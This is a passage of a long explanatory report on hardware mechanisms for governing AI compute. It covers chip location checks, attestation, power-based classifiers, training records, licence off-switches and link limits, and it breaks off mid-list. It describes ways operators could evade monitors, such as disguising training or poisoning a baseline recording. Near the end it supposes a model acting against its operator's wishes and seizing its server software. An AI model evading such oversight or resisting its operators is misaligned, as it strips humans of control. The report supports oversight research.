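The June text gives the Commerce Department more discretion than the committee's March version did. The March version called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text calls for it to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations. The March version also said that the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that fail a check, but the June text says that it "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could discover that a chip was missing and have no obligation under this law to tell the government. The department could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and it found its other export powers inadequate to deal with foreign rivals.

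Supporters sometimes overstate what the Act forbids. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that it "bans backdoors, kill switches, and spyware". The June text says only that the section does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, such as a kill switch (which turns a chip off remotely) or geofencing (which stops it from working outside a set area). The section also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses do not stop a manufacturer from adding such a function, and they leave the department's powers under other laws in place.

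Because audits count, Commerce could carry out the Act without requiring timed signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random and that a company with advance notice can move incriminating equipment. An audit that checks each chip's identity would make it harder to fill a rack with substitutes, but the owner could still bring the real chips back for the inspection. Frequent timed signals would give the owner much less opportunity to do this.

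The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the defence bill. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July 2026. The Senate had failed to begin debate on its version eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, so negotiators still had to settle the final package. On 4 December Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach the Act. They said the Act and its two companion bills had undergone "minimal changes".

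At that point the negotiators had not released the final text, which both chambers still had to pass and the president still had to sign. Eastland described the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice of methods. Other parts of the June wording, such as the weaker reporting duty, could have changed.

### Nvidia's own tracking

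Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement, under which some neoclouds outside the US must verify which chips they have and where the chips are, so that Commerce can audit them. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

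Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. The program on each server can read the machine's condition but cannot change its settings, and NVIDIA has published the source code so that customers can see what the program collects. Customers view their chips by "compute zones", which include groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. NVIDIA's May 2026 description of the service does not mention timed signals or landmark servers.

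If the location comes from the enrolment record, the customer supplied it and could have lied. Attestation would still prove that a particular chip exists and is running somewhere, which helps prevent double counting. Adding a timed reply would tie that chip to a region. Nvidia may have built a timed reply into the version it will require, but the published description does not establish that it has.

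The service also has a gap in its coverage of Hopper GPUs, which it can attest only to a limited extent. Hopper GPUs include the H100, which vendors sell openly at a market in Shenzhen, according to a New York Times report cited by Transformer. The H100 demonstration suggests Nvidia could narrow this gap with software.

Nvidia's requirement is also weak because it applies to cloud companies that Nvidia knows about and can refuse to supply, while by Huang's own account the chips go missing several sales later. A distributor that resells servers to a shell company may never install the program. The Act would reach further because it would apply to every covered chip sent abroad, whoever ends up with it.

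### Feasibility, cost and lost sales

Apart from fears of backdoors, which Chinese authorities have raised with Nvidia, the industry's main objections concern feasibility, cost and competition. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. They wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale".

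The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that this is circular, because the trade bodies oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Representative Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia supports this, although, according to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives never put anything in writing.

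Together with the H100 prototype, these statements make it hard to argue that the method cannot work. But people who want a larger trial can reasonably ask how often chips that are where they should be will fail the check. Suppose Commerce requires a daily check of a million exported chips, and network congestion, repairs and power cuts make one in a thousand fail. That would produce a thousand false alerts a day. Repeating the checks would remove many of them, but a demonstration on a few chips cannot show how many. A trial in several countries could measure this within months, and Commerce has time under the Act to run one before its deadline.

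The companies also argued that changing a chip's design takes two or three years. This is a weak objection to timed signals. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed for this method. The June text also does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks.

The known technical costs are small. In research cited by Transformer, IAPS estimates that the necessary firmware update would cost perhaps less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy fewer than 500 H100s. These estimates exclude the staff who would run the system, answer alerts and visit sites, which could well cost more than the servers. IAPS favours location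 verification, so an independent estimate would be valuable. The June text would require Commerce to produce one.

Some data centres keep their machines off outside networks for security, so a distant landmark cannot reach the chips there. The Act's supporters point out that these sites could use audits or company statements instead. That answers the legal objection, but the least accessible sites would then rely on the methods that depend most on the owner's cooperation.

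The argument about competition is harder to settle. Trade groups fear that foreign customers will avoid tracked American chips and that rivals such as Huawei will gain. Supporters argue that tracking would help exports, because a government that cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers will restrict whole regions. The June text lends the supporters' argument some weight because it includes a request for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

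Recent policy only partly supports their case. The Standard reports that on 17 November the Commerce Department announced limits on exports of advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Supporters hope to avoid this kind of broad restriction. But Chinese companies had been using data centres in those countries to train models remotely, and a location check would have found nothing wrong with the chips, so better tracking might not have prevented the restriction.

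Customers may also worry about who sees the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would hold the location records and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text would let Commerce verify locations itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman would make that record compulsory because it could later help inspectors check compliance with an international treaty. The record would also give foreign buyers more reason to object.

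### An approved chip in an approved place

A reliable location check would make it harder to secretly assemble a large cluster of smuggled chips. This would help enforce export rules, which affect which developers can train the most powerful models. The check's value for safety depends on whether the rules keep chips from the people most likely to cause harm. The rules also change with policy. Eastland notes that the Trump administration has allowed some sales to China of the H200, a Hopper chip, while continuing to oppose sales of Blackwell chips.

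The check reveals much less about who uses the chip. A company abroad can rent the chip remotely, or the data centre can change owners without any servers moving. In either case, the chip's replies would reach the landmark as quickly as before.

A location check gives no information about the model a chip is running. One H100 in a licensed data centre in Kuala Lumpur might be running a customer-service assistant, while another in the same data centre runs stolen weights that a thief has retrained to help with cyberattacks. Both chips would pass the check, because both would sign the random number and answer in a few milliseconds.

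## Can a chip prove what software it runs and what it was used for?

The two H100s in Kuala Lumpur pass the same location check because the check does not involve their software. Chips already on sale can also provide evidence about software if their owner is willing. For example, a company that offers a chatbot can give outsiders good evidence of which model a server is running and which safeguards surround it. It is much harder to prove what a chip did last month.

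### What is running now

The proof relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. Changing a single weight in a model changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot runs a particular model behind a classifier that blocks questions about weapons. The developer writes a program that loads the weights, stops if their hash differs from the published one, and passes every question and answer through the classifier. An outside auditor reads the program and records its hash.

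The server then starts the program in confidential-computing mode. The main processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result, and the GPU attests to its own firmware. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after both checks succeed. If the program's hash matches the auditor's, the server loaded the audited program, which would have rejected any other weights. The hardware then stops the operator from altering the program in memory.

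Users also need an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. Otherwise the company could show the auditor one server and send users' questions to another.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that an auditor could test a model without seeing its weights. The developer would load the weights into the protected area, the auditor would load secret test questions, and only the score would come out.

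A successful check identifies the model and the classifier, but it does not show that either works well. If the auditor overlooked a flaw in the program, the program will still pass every time.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Near-term mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that require R&D are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari rates attestation built on today's commercial systems as near-term, but says that using it to prove facts about a workload to a regulator requires R&D, partly because confidential computing does not yet support several GPUs at once.

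That reason no longer holds for a single server, since Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links. But the largest training runs use thousands of chips in many servers, and confidential mode blocks the fast, direct data route between GPUs in different servers. Ansari's doubts about such runs therefore still seem justified.

### Keeping weights from the data centre's staff

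The same combination of attestation and encryption can protect a model from the people who run the data center. The developer stores the weights on the cloud company's disks in encrypted form and keeps the key. When a server starts, it sends its signed measurements to the developer. The developer's system checks them and returns the key in a form that only the server's protected area can open. The server then decrypts the weights inside that area.

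An administrator who copied the server's memory would get only encrypted data, and so would an intruder with an administrator's powers. The developer's own staff could still leak the weights, because some of them control the key.

### What protection costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely, mostly because the tests used different workloads. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested one model at a time on typical queries. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a cloud server receiving requests at a steady rate. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a server that kept swapping models in and out of the GPU's memory, which meant encrypting and decrypting each one. Asad and Grunseid tested the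 same Blackwell server with protection on and off.

The table gives the output lost as a share of normal output. Some papers instead give it as a share of the output from the slower, protected run, so their published percentages are larger.

| Chip | Work | Output lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 | Typical queries, model with 8 billion weights | 7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Hopper H100 | Typical queries, model with 70 billion weights | about 0% | Zhu and colleagues |
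| Hopper H100 | Steady requests, models with 7 and 30 billion weights | 15% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Hopper H100 | Constant swapping of models | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Blackwell B200 | Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Blackwell B200 | Inference on one GPU, adapted software | usually under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Blackwell B200 | Inference on eight GPUs, adapted software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
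| Blackwell B200 | Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Blackwell B200 | Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | about 19% | Asad and Grunseid |

How much encryption slows the GPU depends heavily on software. The encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends the GPU a command. In one test, each round of token generation involved about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay, and other changes let the GPU keep computing while it sends tokens back. Encrypting the links between GPUs also reduces their bandwidth by about 10% to 18%, and software cannot remove that loss. Training slows down more because it sends a lot of data over those links.

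The table cannot show how much Blackwell improved on Hopper, because the researchers used different models and software. The Blackwell results come from two employees of a company called Confidential.ai, who tested a single server and did not audit its security. Wang and colleagues had secure boot turned off, so their figures may not match those of a fully secured server. Still, a loss of about 3% would be acceptable to many companies that serve models. A 10% loss of speed would add about 11 days to a 100-day training run.

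### Recognising training from power and network data

Attestation identifies software when it loads. A regulator who wants to know whether a data centre trained a large model last spring needs a record of what the chips did. Cloud companies already keep the least intrusive records for billing and maintenance, including how many chips each customer rented, for how long, and their power and network use. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable for oversight, but they don't cover companies that use their own chips.

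Electricity meters cover those companies too. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A meter can register such a load, but its readings don't show whether the load came from training or from a climate simulation.

Workload classification tries to distinguish AI training from other workloads by measuring power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the chips are. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data such as the MIT Supercloud dataset. These results apply to cooperative conditions, where nobody tried to disguise training as something else. Ansari rates the method as currently deployable in that setting and near-term against operators who try to evade it.

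Even with honest operators, 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if undeclared training were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training runs and the classifier mislabels 5% of each group. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so about five out of six flags would be mistaken. A regulator could use a flag as a reason to ask questions but not as proof of a violation.

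Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, but researchers have since begun to do so. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They used a sensor because the operator's software collects the chip's own power readings and could invent them or replay old ones. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

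Training stands out mainly because of the step that adjusts the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's arithmetic units do less and its power use dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four methods of hiding the pattern, including slowing training down and mixing it with decoy inference. These reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. When a classifier was trained on three of the methods and tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of cases for all but one method.

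The exception was low-rank adaptation (LoRA) scattered among decoy inference. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The classifier detected only 48% to 88% of these cases, but adding a rule to detect the power dip raised the rate to at least 98%. LoRA limits how much a developer can change a model, but it might be enough to remove the safeguards from a stolen one.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a program that detects undeclared work from a chip's electric current. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the inspector records the current during that work. The program then raises an alarm if the current later looks different, so the inspector does not have to anticipate every way of hiding other work. On one H200 running a small model, the program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within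 declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If that false-alarm rate held across a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors would still get about 27,000 false alarms a day. This estimate is very uncertain because the rate is based on one alarm. Inspectors would probably have to look for many chips raising alarms together, as would happen during a large training run.

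An operator can also sabotage the method by secretly training while the inspector makes the reference recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level. In one test, the program then missed all the training that ran alongside inference and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still detected ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with ordinary training would have thought it worked.

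A good classifier can provide evidence that a chip was training a model, but not what data was used, how large the run was or what the model can do. The experiments on disguised training also rely on someone attaching a sensor to each chip and keeping it secure, and both experiments used a single H200.

### Counting operations on the chip

A rule based on training compute requires a total of the compute used, which a meter on the chip could supply. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers use them to find faults and improve performance, and Ansari warns that people can access them through the firmware. Using them for oversight would be cheap, but would mainly suit operators the regulator already trusts.

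A more secure meter would need new circuits. One proposal spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The blocks would also stop the chip when its allowance ran out. Another proposal puts the meter in a separate processor next to the chip. Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring R&D.

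A trustworthy meter would prove how many operations one chip performed between two dates. It would not distinguish training from weather forecasting, or one training run from two. The regulator would have to add up the readings from every chip used in a run, which is difficult if the developer splits the work among several cloud companies. One advantage of the count is that it reveals almost nothing about the model.

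### Re-running part of the training

An inspector who needs to know how a developer trained a model can ask for the training record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method that uses snapshots, each containing the part of the model in one chip's memory or a hash of that part. The developer also keeps a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at different times.

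The inspector later chooses some of the chips' snapshots and asks for a transcript that explains them. To check the transcript, the inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the listed data with the listed settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should match closely, but perhaps not exactly, because repeated runs can differ slightly. If the developer left some of the data out of the transcript, the difference should be larger.

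Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training. As *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out, a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. So the inspector checks a sample. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspector picks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

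*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

Suppose a transcript has 1,000 equal segments and 50 are false. Checking 60 at random uses 6% of the original compute and gives a 95% chance of catching the developer. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 6%. Random checks therefore work well against a developer who made up much of the record, but poorly against one who hid a short period of training on forbidden data. Inspectors can also look for false segments by testing whether a checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on most recently.

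This method can verify almost everything about a training run, including the model's design and data, but the inspector needs all of the developer's secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the training in a data centre that both sides trust. They estimate that saving snapshots on individual chips is one to five years away. Ansari rates proof of training as requiring R&D because nobody has yet developed a protocol that is both efficient and provably secure.

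The records also have to be authentic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would hash everything that enters or leaves and give the inspector only the hashes. If the inspector later asked for a particular message, the operator could not alter it without changing the hash. With 3,200 random requests, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

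The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### A second processor that watches the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would combine several of these checks in one device and keep the developer's secrets from the inspector. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, later called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this second processor, which can also read some of the chip's internal state.

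For example, a developer might agree to stay under a compute limit and not to use a certain dataset. The guarantee processor would count the chip's operations and compare hashes of the training data with hashes of the forbidden files. In a large run, the processors would encrypt the links between their chips and combine their counts without counting any operation twice. At the end, they would sign a statement that the developer had kept to both rules. The inspector would check the signatures without seeing the weights or the data.

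Hashes would catch only exact copies of the forbidden files, so a developer could evade them by changing one character in each file. A real rule would need a program that recognises similar material, which the guarantee processor can run because it is a general-purpose computer. Petrie and colleagues also suggest rules that limit dataset size, require safety tests during training, or encrypt the finished weights so that only other FlexHEG devices can use them.

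Both sides need to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing its hardware design and software so that anyone could look for hidden functions. New rules would take effect only after an agreed number of parties had signed them, such as four of six governments. The device would not report to anyone without its owner's permission, and it could work without an internet connection. It could also block forbidden work, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats this as optional, so a government could use the device only to verify claims.

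The design has unsolved engineering problems. A processor that handles all of an AI chip's traffic might slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much. The signed statements are worthless if the owner can open the enclosure and tamper with the processor unnoticed. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider adding the equipment to existing chips as well as building it into new ones. One option is to adapt the network card that already handles a server's traffic.

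In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was under way, using off-the-shelf parts that cost less than $5,000 a unit, though it was not meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari still rated FlexHEG as requiring R&D. Some related technology was further along by late 2026. Confidential computing on eight GPUs was working on commercial hardware, and sensors outside the chip had detected hidden training in laboratory tests. Neither technology includes a sealed enclosure or a processor that can check a training run against agreed rules.

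### Showing that a run stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP

A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a new rule sets the same threshold, and a developer wants to show that its latest model falls below that. The developer has declared 20,000 chips, which it used for 100 days to train a model with 400 billion weights on 29 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, the training took 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.9 × 10¹³), or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

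The inspector can start with the number of chips. If each has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the most they could have done in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) is

*20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

This is above the threshold, so the chip count does not show whether the chips crossed it. A count below about 11,600 would have ruled that out, because so few chips could not have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, even at top speed.

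If secure meters on the declared chips recorded a total of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, those chips stayed under the threshold, whatever they were computing. Without meters, the inspector could re-run part of the training to check that the model, data and checkpoints are consistent with each other. But the chips could in theory have done another 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period, so the inspector would also need power or network records to check that they had not been training something else.

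Suppose the developer has another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building. It copies the last checkpoint there and continues training for another 100 days. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, this adds about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to about 1.04 × 10²⁶. The meters on the declared chips are still accurate and the re-run segments still match, but the finished model is over the threshold.

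Undeclared chips also make the training record easier to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines partial re-runs with an account of all the developer's compute. The account limits how much compute a developer could use to fake the record, but a developer with secret chips can exceed that limit.

The inspector might still catch the developer when it releases the model. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. If the developer ran the new model on declared chips, attestation could reveal that the model's hash did not match the last checkpoint in the record. To avoid this, the developer would have to run the model on its secret chips too.

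A proof about the whole developer therefore depends on finding all of its chips. Ten thousand chips would draw about 10 megawatts, and an estimated 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024. The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, points out that anyone setting a compute threshold must also decide which types of chip to track. The survey covers AI accelerators and leaves open whether someone could break an agreement with consumer GPUs or ordinary processors, which a registry of AI chips would not list.

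## Can a chip limit or stop a dangerous use?

Meters and training records can show that a developer crossed a compute threshold, but usually only after the model exists. Some researchers therefore propose chips that can stop or slow the computation. A chip could stop when its permission expires, block fast connections to chips outside a small group, or slow down when someone detects danger.

### A licence that runs out

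Under offline licensing, a chip does a set amount of work and then stops until its owner loads a new license. Researchers at CNAS and RAND outlined the idea. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) presents a version that a manufacturer could send to existing chips as a firmware update.

Each licence is a small file containing an allowance of work, the identity number of one chip and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip then follows these steps:

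1. After secure boot has checked the firmware, the firmware looks for a stored licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is plausible, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. The matching public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who replaced it would break the manufacturer's own signature.
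3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chips do not need a network connection. An owner can collect their identity numbers, email them to the regulator and load the licences it sends back.

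Suppose a licence allows 10²¹ operations. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use it up in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% of that speed, the average assumed in the earlier examples, the licence would last 29 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 100,000 of these licences, or about 3.5 for each of its 29,000 chips. The regulator would therefore have three chances to interrupt a 100-day run, at the renewals around days 29, 58 and 87.

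A refusal takes effect only when the current licence runs out. If the regulator learned on day 30 that the developer was training something dangerous, the chips could keep running for another four weeks, or longer if the owner had saved up spare licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. Smaller allowances would shorten the delay but require more frequent renewals.

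The regulator could refuse a licence to one owner, for example after inspectors found chips missing, or withhold everyone's licences if a new model showed very dangerous abilities. Petrie leaves open which organisation should decide but recommends against chip manufacturers, which might not refuse licences, to avoid bad publicity.

Petrie's design counts clock cycles instead of operations. Clock cycles are the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Every AI chip can count them, and the count closely follows how long the chip has been in use. The example licence in the proposal allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 8.2 days on a chip with a 1.41 GHz clock. A chip that spends half that time waiting for data uses up the licence just as quickly as a busy one. Counting cycles therefore suits a regulator who only wants to switch chips on or off, but it is a poor measure of training compute.

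Other meters would make licensing more selective. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that a chip could count the data it exchanges with other chips. A large training run would then use up the allowance faster than work on a single chip. When the allowance ran out, the chip could also restrict one function, such as memory transfers, instead of stopping completely.

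### What licensing does to ordinary work

Approved owners could automate most of the paperwork, but they would lose any unused allowance whenever a chip lost power. To keep that allowance, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not. Recording which licences a chip has used is easier, because the chip can burn tiny fuses that nobody can reset.

Petrie estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuses. Each licence would burn one, so with 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Each restart would also require a new licence, so a chip that restarted often could run out of fuses early. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead send the regulator a new random number at each start-up and wait for a signed reply. This needs no fuses, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every power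 cut.

Companies already sell chips with similar controls. Intel sells server processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. In 2021, Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than the mining restriction because the chip doesn't have to detect what type of work it is doing.

This simplicity also makes the control blunt. The regulator can ask applicants what the work is for, but the firmware limits only how much computing the chip does. An approved cloud company could rent a licensed chip to a customer who runs a stolen model on it. If the regulator then refused to renew the chip's licence, the chip would also stop doing harmless work, such as weather forecasting.

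*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development. It rates the firmware version as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. An owner who gets around the firmware's check removes the restriction from the entire chip.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the licence check into the silicon thousands of times, as small security blocks that each control an essential part of the chip. One block might control a circuit that adds numbers, and another a circuit that routes data left or right according to its address. If a block has no allowance, its circuit stops working and the chip's calculations fail. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

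Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. The authority returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuit, then adds to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it permits. Each licence works for only one random number, so an old licence can't be reused and the block doesn't need fuses to record it.

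Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", after the handle a train driver must hold to keep the train from braking. An ordinary off-switch works only if a signal reaches the chip, and a thief could prevent that by keeping the chip disconnected in a shielded room. A chip with a deadman's switch would stop working there because it would no longer receive the signal it needs to keep running.

The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would add only about 0.5% to an H100's transistors, but fitting them among the existing circuits would complicate the chip's physical design. A manufacturer also could not add the blocks to chips it had already made.

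Renewing the licences creates a less obvious problem. At 16 bytes for each random number, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes per renewal. Petrie gives about 10 kilobytes, which would match a chip with roughly 600 blocks. With 29,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each, every renewal would send out 4.6 gigabytes of random-looking data. Encrypted model weights look random too, so a data centre that isolates its machines to protect weights would have reason to worry that they could be hidden in this data. The 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example would fit into about 30 renewals.

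### When an off-switch fails

A network failure could shut down honest users' chips as well as stolen ones. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. Losing every copy of the authority's signing keys would be worse, because it would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

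The large number of blocks makes the switch harder to defeat but also creates more places where a fault could occur. Suppose one block in a million jams in the off position. With 10,000 blocks per chip, about 1% of chips, or 290 of the 29,000 in the example, would have a jammed block. Factory tests could catch many of these, but not faults that develop later. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use but argues that manufacturers could control the risk as they do for the many other circuit blocks in a modern chip.

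The embedded version is no more selective than licensing in firmware. Petrie suggests that future blocks could permit only particular model weights or approved kinds of work, which would be much more useful against a stolen model. A block that only counts operations cannot do this, and Petrie leaves the design of one that could to later research.

### Keeping chips in small groups

A regulator could also leave each chip running at full speed but limit how many can work together. RAND researchers proposed this in 2024 as the "fixed set". The manufacturer or data centre assembles chips into a pod, with fast links between them but only a slow connection to anything outside.

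This restricts training because the chips must keep sharing their results. In a common arrangement, each group of chips trains a copy of the model on different data, and the groups average their proposed changes to the weights before continuing. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples, one set of changes fills 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 11 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. According to Ansari, the revoked 2023 US executive order used that network speed in its definition of a large cluster. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the same changes takes almost 19 minutes. If each round of arithmetic lasted ten seconds, groups with the slower connection would spend about 99% of their time waiting.

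A pod of 256 chips working alone, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, would need about 31 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But it could run a stolen 70-billion-weight model for many users, or retrain it on a billion tokens in just over an hour, which might be enough to remove the model's safeguards. Limiting chips to a fixed set therefore hinders large jobs much more than small ones, and many dangerous uses are small. Faster chips would also weaken the limit unless manufacturers made new pods smaller.

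A more flexible version would give each chip an adjustable cap on how many other chips it can connect to. Chips would verify each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data. A regulator could sign an instruction to raise the cap for an approved developer or lower it later. The chips would periodically check for changes and shut down any connections over the new cap.

Someone still has to decide whether software or hardware enforces the cap. The software that manages a cluster can monitor all of it, but the owner controls that software. A chip or network switch is harder to alter but may detect only its immediate neighbours. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting everything that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys only to chips in the permitted group. Blackwell GPUs already have encrypted links between them, but the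 scheme would also need a system that issues keys according to a regulator's cap.

### How well the link limit holds

Most ordinary users would notice a fixed set less than a licence, since jobs that fit inside a pod would run normally. It would hinder users with legitimate work that needs thousands of chips, such as large scientific simulations. Repairs would also be awkward, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a pod that rejects chips from outside the set would reject replacements too. Researchers have not settled how an operator could replace a broken chip without creating a way to enlarge the pod.

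Better training methods are a more serious threat to the idea. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced models that performed comparably. In the example above, a hundredfold saving would cut the average exchange at 1 gigabit per second from 19 minutes to 11 seconds. The pods would then spend almost half their time computing, even if they could not compute while exchanging data.

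Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable" and would use them only alongside controls on total compute. Their doubts are more credible because they want a way to halt large training runs. An evader may also need to tamper with only a few chips, which could then pass the averaged changes between pods, whereas defeating offline licensing would require tampering with every chip in the run.

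### Slowing a chip while it runs

Licences and link limits are poorly suited to stopping a model that acts against its operator's wishes on an approved chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Princeton University engineers Ma and Forzani and two colleagues, proposes controls for this case. The model may control the software on its server, so the controls have no software interface. When they receive a valid command, they reduce the chip's access to its own memory.

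The design relies on differences between kinds of memory. A GPU keeps the model's weights in its main memory. Its L2 cache, a smaller and faster store that all the cores share, holds copies of recently used data. Each core also has its own "shared memory", which is faster still. The researchers chose four adjustable resources in these faster stores:

- To shrink the L2 cache, a mask stops the chip from placing new data in some parts of it.
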